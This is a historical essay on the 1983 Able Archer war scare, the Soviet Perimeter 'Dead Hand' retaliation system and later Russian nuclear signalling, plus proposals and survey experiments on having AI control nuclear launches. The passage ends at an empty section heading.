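Able Archer was a command-post exercise that NATO held every autumn. Headquarters staff exchanged messages to practise requesting permission to use nuclear weapons and passing on the order, while most of the forces they commanded were simulated. In November 1983 NATO ordered no real alert, but Soviet air units in East Germany received orders to arm some of their aircraft and keep them ready to fly at 30 minutes' notice. Historians still disagree about how worried Soviet leaders were.

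Relations were already bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month a satellite falsely reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm. The United States was also about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners wrongly believed that these could reach Moscow. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the planners' estimate of their warning time as about eight minutes.

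### What NATO rehearsed

The exercise's fictional war, described in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021), began in Yemen, drew in both superpowers and spread to Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet troops then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO fired nuclear weapons at cities in Eastern Europe and, when that failed to stop the advance, launched an all-out attack.

Soviet intelligence always monitored the annual Able Archer exercise, but the 1983 version had new features. In earlier years the scripted forces started at General Alert, NATO's highest stage. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise raised them from normal readiness to General Alert in steps, much as a DEFCON level might change in a real crisis. According to a British intelligence summary published by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had also substantially changed the procedures and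 message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that staff practised moving to an alternate war headquarters, and that participants sometimes mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes". Earlier in the same series of manoeuvres, Autumn Forge, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

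The National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the NATO exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

### What the KGB told its agents to look for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. Providing early warning of such a strike became the top task of the KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The program was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, with the word for "surprise" added.

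According to the Board, agents had to report on, among other things, Reagan's airborne headquarters and the airfields it used, the agency responsible for civil defence, and movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. A February 1983 directive to KGB offices in London and elsewhere in NATO countries estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. It also described NATO's nuclear consultations as probably one of the stages of immediate preparation for an attack.

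A later KGB catalogue, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive dates to November 1984, was more detailed. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* counts 292 indicators in the KGB's lists, many of them about offices in Washington and one about the White House car park. Agents were also to watch for officials suddenly leaving dinners, museums moving their collections, and farmers slaughtering large numbers of livestock.

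### The computer model and its inputs

The Board reported that the KGB had been running a computer model of the balance of power since 1979. The model held about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 people entered new data, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results every month.

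The model fixed American power at 100 and gave Soviet power as a share of it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and have a comfortable margin at 70. They treated 40 as a critical threshold, and in 1984 the score was 45. In a partly redacted passage, the Board mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the model was linked to military plans, and could not say how much the model influenced the Politburo. It suspected that Soviet leaders might have trusted a numerical score because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

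The score measured strength, and KGB analysts inferred intent from it by assuming that a United States with a decisive lead might be inclined to attack. The danger on this scale could therefore rise without any hostile act. If Soviet power stayed constant while American power grew by an eighth, the score would drop from 45 to 40, even if much of that growth was economic.

Agents' reports also went into the database, and these tended to be alarming. Most officers in London who worked on RYAN did not believe an attack was coming, but Moscow wanted evidence, so they sent what they could find. One report, about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base, came from a British newspaper and reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Another described a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of warning signs. In March 1984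 headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

A blood drive should raise the estimate of an attack only if blood drives are more common before a war than in an ordinary month. The reports arrived without context or precise sources, so analysts in Moscow had little way of judging this. Moscow required a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new, which could have given it a record of periods when nothing unusual happened, but the London office often failed to send one. The Board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. The Board's best examples of this cycle come from the spring of 1984, after Able Archer, though the London office had already sent some alarmist material in 1983.

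It is unclear how much of this system was working in November 1983. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* uses East German files to argue that RYAN was still a research project run by a KGB institute. In early October the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the Stasi, the East German security service, that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had yet to be taken. Officials were still debating which indicators to include, and many doubted that computers could do the job. Wolf's *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) records that KGB experts were still explaining a new early-detection system to the Stasi in August 1984.

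Both accounts may be partly right. Miles accepts that agents had their orders from February 1983, but the Board reports no computer score for that autumn. The biased reporting is therefore much better documented than the computer's influence on Soviet leaders.

### Which Soviet forces changed readiness

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe in 1983, described a Soviet order of 2 November to the fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany in a 1989 memorandum, which the State Department later printed in an official history. Command posts had to work around the clock, and each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied everywhere, that meant at least 108 armed aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem, which suggested to Perroots's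 analysts that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

A month later American signals intelligence reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The Board added that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units, and that Soviet aircraft had flown more than 36 intelligence missions. About a third of Soviet Air Force units took similar measures, though the rest of that passage is blacked out.

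Soviet commanders also stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Unlike SAC in October 1969, they kept this secret, and the Americans did not notice for about a week. The pause included a weekend and the 7 November holiday for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, so it had an innocent explanation.

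The alert was limited, and American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. According to Miles, some missile bases raised their readiness and practised launches, but their officers were told this was because of the holiday.

Perroots saw the first report on 5 November, and his commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots advised waiting. American bases in Europe, including his own, were then simulating the preparation of combat aircraft. He later learned that analysts in Moscow had expected a real attack to begin from State Orange, a NATO alert stage that the exercise had already simulated. If the Americans had started arming real aircraft, Soviet observers would have seen something very close to what they feared. Perroots wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known more. The Soviet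 units stood down within days, without an exchange between the governments.

### Whether Soviet leaders expected an attack

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They pointed out that only selected air units had raised their readiness, and reasoned that a government expecting a NATO attack would have done much more.

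The Board thought this far too confident after reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. It had little doubt that the Soviets were "genuinely worried", but found it hard to gauge how much. It thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a strike launched under cover of the exercise. It also doubted that American intelligence would have seen all the warning signs, since Soviet commanders had ordered many of the steps in secret.

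The Board mainly criticized the analysts' method. It wanted them to estimate both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that Soviet talk of war was propaganda. But mistaking real fear for propaganda could lead to provocative exercises, while the opposite mistake would do little harm.

Some Soviet material supports the Board. On 11 November the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, told senior officers that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares". In February 1984 an article in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's confidential journal, complained that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. Defence ministers often make statements like Ustinov's. The article is better evidence because it was not meant for Western readers, but it concerned NATO's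 exercises in general.

Miles relies on East German and Czechoslovak archives and on later interviews with Soviet officials. East German officers knew much of the exercise script beforehand and advised that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet military listeners monitored NATO's nuclear release channels and believed they would recognise a real order. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, said the exercise never came up at its meetings. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed domestic business, whereas it had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down. This is strong evidence that the Politburo did not consider striking first. It is weaker evidence about commanders in East Germany and Poland, and the Politburo had little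 reason to discuss the exercise once it had ended harmlessly.

Miles also argues that many accounts of a near-disaster rest on a single witness, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but no copy has turned up. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for the telegram, but it does not affect the evidence for the air alert, which came from intercepted signals. Perroots noted that Gordievsky had known nothing about that alert.

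The sceptics' evidence also includes memories that may be unreliable. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior figure on the General Staff, said in 1991 that war "was not considered imminent". But the Board cites a 1984 report, whose source remains secret, in which Akhromeyev called war imminent.

The date the alert ended matters because it bears on whether Soviet commanders feared a hidden attack. Miles puts it at 9 November, the day the script turned to nuclear weapons, when commanders with that fear would be unlikely to have relaxed. The Board reports that flights were suspended until the 10th and the alert was over by the 11th, which suggests instead that units stayed ready for almost the whole exercise. The start date of the exercise is also uncertain. The British summary gives 2 November, Perroots the 3rd and the Board the 7th. In Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), Nate Jones used an Air Force report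 written after the exercise to reject the earlier start dates.

The available evidence suggests that some Soviet air commanders probably took seriously the possibility that the exercise was cover for an attack. There is no good evidence that the top Soviet leaders expected one.

### What remains closed

Censors have blacked out nearly all the signals intelligence in the Board's study, including details of what the air units did. The British government has withheld most of its own report, *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO*. Gordon Barrass, who served on the British intelligence committee, says the report is less alarming than the Board's study. Most of the relevant Soviet files, including the KGB's, are also closed.

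Access to the records has recently worsened. In 2024 a US appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original of Perroots's memorandum. The State Department then removed 15 pages about Able Archer, including the published text of the memorandum, from its official history. The National Security Archive put the pages back online in November 2025.

### A rehearsal that could look like a plan

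NATO's planners wrote the alert phases and release messages to train their own staffs. But the KGB's directive of February 1983 had described nuclear consultations as a likely step towards an attack, so the rehearsal could count as a warning sign. Keeping Reagan out of the exercise was the only measure meant to reassure Moscow, and Soviet observers could easily have missed it.

Perroots later suggested moving the exercise away from the November holiday, because the two together made Soviet behaviour too hard to interpret. By the spring of 1984 some American officials thought the United States should tell the Soviet Union about nuclear exercises in advance. Colin Powell, then a general working for the defence secretary, wrote that another exercise planned for that year, Night Train 84, might show strength of purpose but "could be perceived as showing an intent for use of nuclear weapons".

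## Perimeter, a Soviet launch system meant to be switched on in a crisis

On 13 November 1984, a year after Able Archer 83, American intelligence tracked what looked like an ordinary test of two Soviet long-range missiles, launched 40 minutes apart. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter. He concluded in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the first missile had carried a radio transmitter that ordered the second to launch.

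The Soviet Union tested Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, a system that would pass on the order to retaliate if a nuclear attack had killed the leaders authorized to give it. Colonel Valery Yarynich was assigned to perfect it, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Unlike the alerts of 1962 to 1983, Perimeter left some steps to machines, which Soviet leaders would have switched on only when they feared an attack.

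### From the switch to the rockets

From the early 1970s Soviet planners expected to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. The plan would fail if nobody was left to give the order, or if the order could not reach the missiles. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that in peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. The leadership activates it by issuing a "preliminary command", which makes the links work and authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself if certain conditions hold.

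Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces at a United Nations research institute in Geneva, believes that the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would have agreed to give the command in a conference call. The decision would not have been prohibitively hard, since the command by itself launches no missiles. They would normally have waited for a warning of incoming missiles. But *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, points out that a leader could also give the command in a crisis without such a warning, while raising the readiness of the forces.

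Once switched on, the system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detects them, it checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, reports that if a link works and 15 minutes to an hour pass with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone can still give orders. If no link works, authority to launch passes to the duty crew in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. Thompson noted that the person on duty could be a minister sent there for the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

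The crew then launches the command rockets, which fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missiles in silos can launch without any action by their own crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the order too.

Writers use the names "Perimeter" and "dead hand" differently. Podvig uses "Perimeter" only for the rockets and their radio links, which are one of several ways to deliver an order. He uses "dead hand" for the whole command system's ability to launch without the leaders. Other writers use both names for everything from the switch to the rockets.

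### How much of it was automatic

In Blair's account, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station outside Moscow, which can then act alone. If the station's devices register a loss of contact and nearby explosions, they put together a launch order and transmit it to rocket sites up to 600 miles away, where the rockets launch automatically. Blair mentions a small team that must carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and describes the rest as totally automated.

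Soviet insiders disagree about whether Perimeter could launch without its crew. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed many of them for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, described a system that the General Staff would switch on only in a crisis and that would then launch everything when its sensors picked up the right combination of light, radiation and pressure. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said he had worked on such a trigger but that Marshal Akhromeyev, of the General Staff, had turned it down. Yarynich always maintained that the crew had to take the last step. David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws heavily on Yarynich, agrees and writes that Soviet planners considered removing the crew but decided that this was too dangerous.

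The best evidence that Perimeter had a human crew is a 1985 Communist Party document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department for military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top leadership would activate in a crisis. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reproduces the passage. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, and Belyakov was in a position to know what it could do. He would hardly have asked for a fully automatic system if the rocket forces had just received one.

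According to the 2001 chapter, the designers originally planned that a leader could activate Perimeter early but would then have to keep ordering it to halt. If no such order arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch automatically. This would have worked even if the leaders died without warning, and would have let them cancel after a false alarm. The planners dropped the idea because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the process once it was running.

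Podvig's description has shifted a little. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter never had an automatic response. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) he accepts that the wider command system could already work automatically in the 1980s, and says only that the Soviet Union did not operate it that way. The distinction between "automated" and "automatic" is subtle in Russian too. Victor Khalin, a retired major general who helped to upgrade one of the reserve command posts, has written that it can now work in both modes. In automated mode machines prepare the launch and an officer turns the key, while in automatic mode the signal goes straight to the key circuit.

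Podvig doubts that having an officer in the system matters much, because an officer ordered to turn a key when a red light comes on is little more than part of the circuit. Podvig worries more about automation earlier in the chain, where staff judge whether a missile warning is real and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

But his own research contains a good counter-example. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the rocket forces. The officers at all but one saw that the order was a mistake and ignored it. But they were judging it on an ordinary day, with no war in prospect. A Perimeter crew would be underground in the middle of a crisis, with dead telephone lines and instruments showing explosions, and would have much less reason to doubt what it saw.

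A crew could matter most after a small attack. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, since it could have been an accident. Suppose one weapon goes off and a communications failure happens to cut off the General Staff at the same time. All the conditions for launch could then be met while the leaders who might have shown restraint are alive but cannot reach the bunker. RAND, an American research institute, lists a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

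### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but puts off announcing it until the next party congress. Dr. Strangelove objects that the machine is pointless if it is kept secret. The same objection applies to Perimeter. American intelligence watched the 1984 test without understanding it, and even Soviet arms negotiators reportedly knew nothing about the system. Blair described it in *The New York Times* in 1993, while James Woolsey was director of the CIA. When Thompson told Woolsey about it in 2009, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

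Belyakov proposed that the leadership switch on the automatic system "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig presumes that the notice was meant to discourage an attack on the leaders, since killing them would no longer prevent retaliation. This would have been a clear case of tying hands, because Soviet leaders would have told Washington that they had given up the choice of whether to retaliate. The idea never won enough support.

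Without an announcement, an adversary would find it almost impossible to tell that Perimeter had been switched on, because the preliminary command travels inside secure networks. If Soviet leaders had issued the command while raising the alert, American satellites would have seen mobile missiles dispersing, submarines leaving port and crews loading bombers, but these would have looked the same whether or not the reserve command post had received its authority. The 2001 chapter warns that an adversary could interpret a high alert as willingness to strike. Moscow could therefore have caused all the alarm of an alert without gaining any deterrence that Perimeter might have added.

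An announcement might not have helped either. Moscow never tried to explain to Washington that its procedures rested on delayed retaliation, and Podvig is not sure the Americans would have listened. Western governments were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and a claim about the wiring of a secret command post would have been harder to check than that promise.

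### Calming the Soviet side

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Russian sources, said the Soviet Union built Perimeter for a different reason, to restrain its own leaders. That would also explain the secrecy. Zheleznyakov said it would "cool down all these hotheads".

A leader who hears that missiles may be on the way has a few minutes to decide whether to launch. Launching at once could start a nuclear war over a computer fault, while waiting could mean losing the ability to respond. Switching on Perimeter makes waiting much safer. If the warning is false, nothing launches because no explosions follow, and if it is true, somebody will retaliate even if the leader is dead. This works even if the adversary knows nothing about the system.

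Podvig's history gives the idea some support. He argues that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them", because planners were satisfied with hitting relatively few targets after an attack. In one Soviet document, planners assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Similarly, he thinks that in the false alarm of September 1983 the General Staff would at worst have gone as far as the preliminary command and then waited for explosions, which would not have come.

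On this evidence, though, Soviet leaders had good reasons to wait even before Perimeter went on duty, so it is hard to say how much the system added. Perimeter also solves only the problem of transmitting the launch order. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in an interview quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* that Perimeter was working and "has even been improved", but that it could launch only the missiles that had survived the first attack. A leader who expected to lose most of the missiles would still feel some pressure to launch quickly. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was preparing to launch while an attack was still under way. Russia's 2020 doctrine went further, reserving the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that missiles are coming.

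Yarynich and Zheleznyakov gave their explanation to an American journalist more than twenty years later, and it presents a frightening machine favourably. It still accounts for the secrecy better than deterrence does. Soviet planners probably wanted guaranteed retaliation above all, and some of them saw the calming effect as a benefit. Russian commentators now tend to present the system as a deterrent. Tyulyubaeva (2026), in a report for Vesti, writes that the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok said on state television in September 2026 that Perimeter exists so that no enemy can hope to escape retaliation by paralysing the leadership.

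### The order of 27 February 2022

Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin told his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff on television to put Russia's "deterrence forces" on a special regime of combat duty. He blamed sanctions and "aggressive statements" by NATO leaders. The phrase matched no alert level that outsiders knew. The Russian state news agency TASS gave two different English versions of it in *Putin orders "special service regime" in Russia's deterrence force*. Many Western news organisations reported that nuclear forces were on high alert.

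In *What Just Happened With Putin's Nuclear Forces?* (Defense One, 2022), Podvig said nobody had heard an announcement like it before. His best guess was that Putin was referring to the command system. It normally cannot transmit a launch order, but Putin might have moved it into a state in which it could. If so, he had issued the preliminary command, which would also activate the Dead Hand.

The next day the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, described the order in much less dramatic terms. He said duty shifts at the control posts of the rocket forces, the Northern and Pacific fleets and the long-range bombers had begun working with extra staff, according to Global Times' *Russia's nuclear triad put on high alert* (2022). On 1 March submarines of the Northern Fleet began exercises in the Barents Sea, and missile units near Irkutsk in Siberia dispersed their launchers in the forest. *Special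 Mode Of Combat Duty* (2022), from PIR Center, a Moscow research group, lists both next to the order. But the navy presented its exercise as practice for winter storms, and Russian missile units regularly practise dispersal.

Shoigu's version is more likely. It explains everything Russia announced, and according to Podvig's later account, Russian leaders would normally issue a preliminary command only after detecting an attack. But an outside observer could not have distinguished a few more officers at their consoles from a command system ready to launch, which is a far more serious step.

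*Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert* (Bugos, 2022) quotes an American official who told reporters that there was no reason to doubt the order but that "how it's manifested itself" was not completely clear. The Pentagon called the step escalatory because a miscalculation could now do more damage. *Key Questions After Putin's Nuclear Announcement* (Lauras, 2022) reports that Western experts who spoke to the news agency AFP thought it was probably a dangerous bluff. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought that nuclear use was still unlikely but more likely than a few weeks earlier. He also suspected that Putin did not know exactly what he wanted the West to do.

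Washington and its allies condemned the order and showed no sign of raising their own alert levels. A few days later the Pentagon postponed a Minuteman III missile test so that Moscow would not misread it. Podvig had called for this kind of response, urging governments to say plainly that brandishing nuclear forces was unacceptable and to avoid nuclear signals of their own. He criticised the French foreign minister for reminding Putin that NATO was also a nuclear alliance.

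President Biden had ruled out sending troops to Ukraine before the invasion, so the order may not have been the reason NATO sent none. After the order, Western governments sent Ukraine far more weapons than they had before it. Moscow never publicly announced that the special regime had ended, so outsiders do not know when it did.

### Medvedev, Trump and two submarines

In July 2025 President Trump cut his deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine from 50 days to between 10 and 12. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote on 28 July that each new ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States. Trump told him to watch his words and said Medvedev was entering "very dangerous territory". On 31 July Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "Dead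 Hand" could be, which he described as not existing in nature.

On 1 August Trump wrote on his social network that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were "more than just that". He did not say where they were going, or whether they carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered. American missile submarines are always on patrol, and the Navy keeps their positions secret. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, answered on 4 August that American submarines were on combat duty anyway, that Moscow did not see an escalation, and that everyone should be very careful with nuclear rhetoric. Trump's envoy met Putin two days later, and the two presidents met in Alaska on 15 August.

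There is no evidence that Russia switched anything on. Medvedev had no authority to do so, and he mentioned the system as a joke that he could disown. He risked nothing by making the remark, so it was poor evidence of Russian resolve. Trump's answer was also hard to check and easy to drop. Peskov defused the exchange by treating the submarines as routine, much as Brezhnev had defused the 1973 alert by not answering it.

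Popular coverage exaggerated the importance of the remark. LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* presented it as Russia's first public mention of the system since 1985, but the commander of the rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, had told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty.

### A bunker in the Urals

In September 2026 *The Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published a joint investigation of Object 1335, a command post inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. They reviewed about 2.5 million documents and public records, many of them procurement files. *The Sunday Times* and Danwatch presented the building work as a reactivation of the Dead Hand, while the Dossier Center avoided that claim. According to The Insider's *Times report says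 Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), contractors bought about 20,000 tonnes of steel for the site and laid 361 kilometres of cable in 2020 alone.

Khalin, a Russian officer, wrote in 2022 that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty. Another officer, a Colonel Andreyev, wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin added that it was technically able to carry out "an automatic retaliatory strike". These are the most specific recent statements by people with inside knowledge, but none is a government announcement.

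Podvig agreed that Russia had upgraded the bunker, but objected that the system could not have been reactivated because it was never switched off. A poster found by the Dossier Center dates the start of the site's construction to 1982, and Podvig sees no sign that its purpose has changed. The site is only one of several reserve command posts. He considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of having nuclear weapons, not a sign of paranoia in Moscow.

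Others saw the work as a response to American strength. Esina (2026), in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, quoted the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis, who thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities, and a Norwegian lecturer who connected the work with the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Those bombs cannot explain the contracts, most of which date from years earlier. Russian state media reported the foreign findings along with comments from experts. In a Vesti report by Belkin (2026), one of these experts, Alexander Kazakov, said that Perimeter had never been off and runs around the clock. The arms control scholar Alexei Arbatov, quoted by BFM.ru (2026), dismissed most foreign reporting on the system as conjecture.

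Perimeter is "never switched off" in the sense that its bunker always has staff and power. But the reserve command post still needs the preliminary command before it can launch on its own authority, so in the sense that matters in a crisis, the system is normally off. The headlines about a reactivated Dead Hand confused the two senses. Foreign readers could easily have concluded that Russia had taken a step towards automatic launch, when the records show building work.

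### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need something similar. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time between detecting an attack and being hit by it, and that a president might soon have too little time to decide anything. They described a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses chosen in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" faster than people can.

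Perimeter was relatively safe because it waits for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, and does not need to act quickly. The system Lowther and McGiffin propose is meant to beat a shrinking warning time, so it would have to act before anything has exploded, using the radar and satellite data that false alarms come from. The American response they want to protect also does not depend wholly on speed, because missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack. Their stronger argument concerns the president and the communications network, since submarines need an order too. But Washington has other ways to deal with that problem. Blair pointed out in 1993 that American commanders had long had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions.

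Most of the replies were hostile. Luke O'Brien, in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), argued that such software learns from data, and that there is no record of real nuclear attacks to train it on. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and was keen to use AI almost everywhere else, said in September 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

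Lowther and McGiffin returned to the argument in 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*. Their case depends on adversaries believing that the system would launch. Soviet planners never tested that belief, but researchers have since examined it in survey experiments.

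## Whether automatic threats are believed: a survey experiment and a formal model

No government is on record as telling an opponent during a crisis that it has put a computer in charge of launching its nuclear weapons, so we have no historical evidence of whether the opponent would believe it. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked Britons how they would react to such an announcement. Hiroto Sawada and three co-authors used a mathematical model to work out what a state could gain by letting a law or an algorithm choose its signals. The surveys concern a machine that fires, while the model concerns one that only sends signals, so evidence about one applies only partly to the other.

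### A threat over Estonia

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) starts from a familiar weakness of nuclear threats. If the target can strike back with nuclear weapons, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide, so the target may assume a bluff. A leader can raise the risk by going on alert or staking their reputation on the threat, but a person still has to decide to launch. A computer weighs the consequences only if it is programmed to, so giving it the decision should tie a leader's hands, in Fearon's sense, more tightly than any public promise. People would still have to build the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it.

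They also expected drawbacks for the side making the threat. People in the target country would see it as more dangerous, want to spend more on defence, be less willing to give up their own nuclear weapons, and think an accident more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz registered all these predictions before collecting any data.

Every respondent read a story set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

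The story then had two versions. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Putin announced that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft deploying, and that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The automatic version added that the launch system had been turned on.

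The hypothetical machine would answer a conventional air strike with a nuclear weapon to protect a conquest. Under Perimeter, by contrast, no one can launch until nuclear weapons have exploded on home soil. Scholars who doubt that nuclear threats can win territory would expect the hypothetical machine's threat to fail.

Respondents then estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. Schwartz and Horowitz call this the threat's credibility. They measured the threat's effectiveness by asking how strongly respondents would support or oppose Britain joining its allies in using missiles or strike aircraft anyway.

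### What the public answered

In September 2023 Schwartz and Horowitz gave the story to 800 British citizens, recruited through the survey company Prolific to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. People who read the automatic version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. They were also less willing to cross the line, and 20% of them strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported using missiles or aircraft, probably in part because Estonia is a NATO member and because some people suspected that Russia was bluffing.

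The automatic version also raised the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, without NATO crossing the line, by more than 13 points. This may help a government that wants to frighten its opponent. It fits Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance," in which the opponent backs away from a danger that nobody fully controls.

The other predicted drawbacks did not appear. Automation made no clear difference to how threatening people found Russia, or to their views on defence spending and disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any nuclear threat had already pushed these answers close to the end of the scale. An earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), supports this with a further comparison. Before reading either nuclear threat, everyone had read a vaguer one, in which Putin warned NATO not to attack and said that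 Russian radars and satellites could detect an attack. The share who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not if NATO went ahead rose from 35% after this warning to 56% after an explicit nuclear threat, and support for crossing the line dropped from 54% to 45%. The explicit threats also made people see Russia as more dangerous and want to spend more on defence, so most of these drawbacks come from threatening nuclear use openly, whether or not the threat is automated.

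In the draft, belief that Russia would carry out the threat accounted for over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to back down. Something else must explain the rest, and fear of an accident is an obvious candidate.

In the 2023 survey, people were told that the computer had the final say. This could have exaggerated the contrast, because a real launch system might well include an override. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, leaving out the sentences about who would make the final decision. People again found the automatic threat more credible and more likely to end in an accident. It also seemed to make them less willing to cross the line, but this time the difference was small enough to be chance.

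### What the Members of Parliament answered

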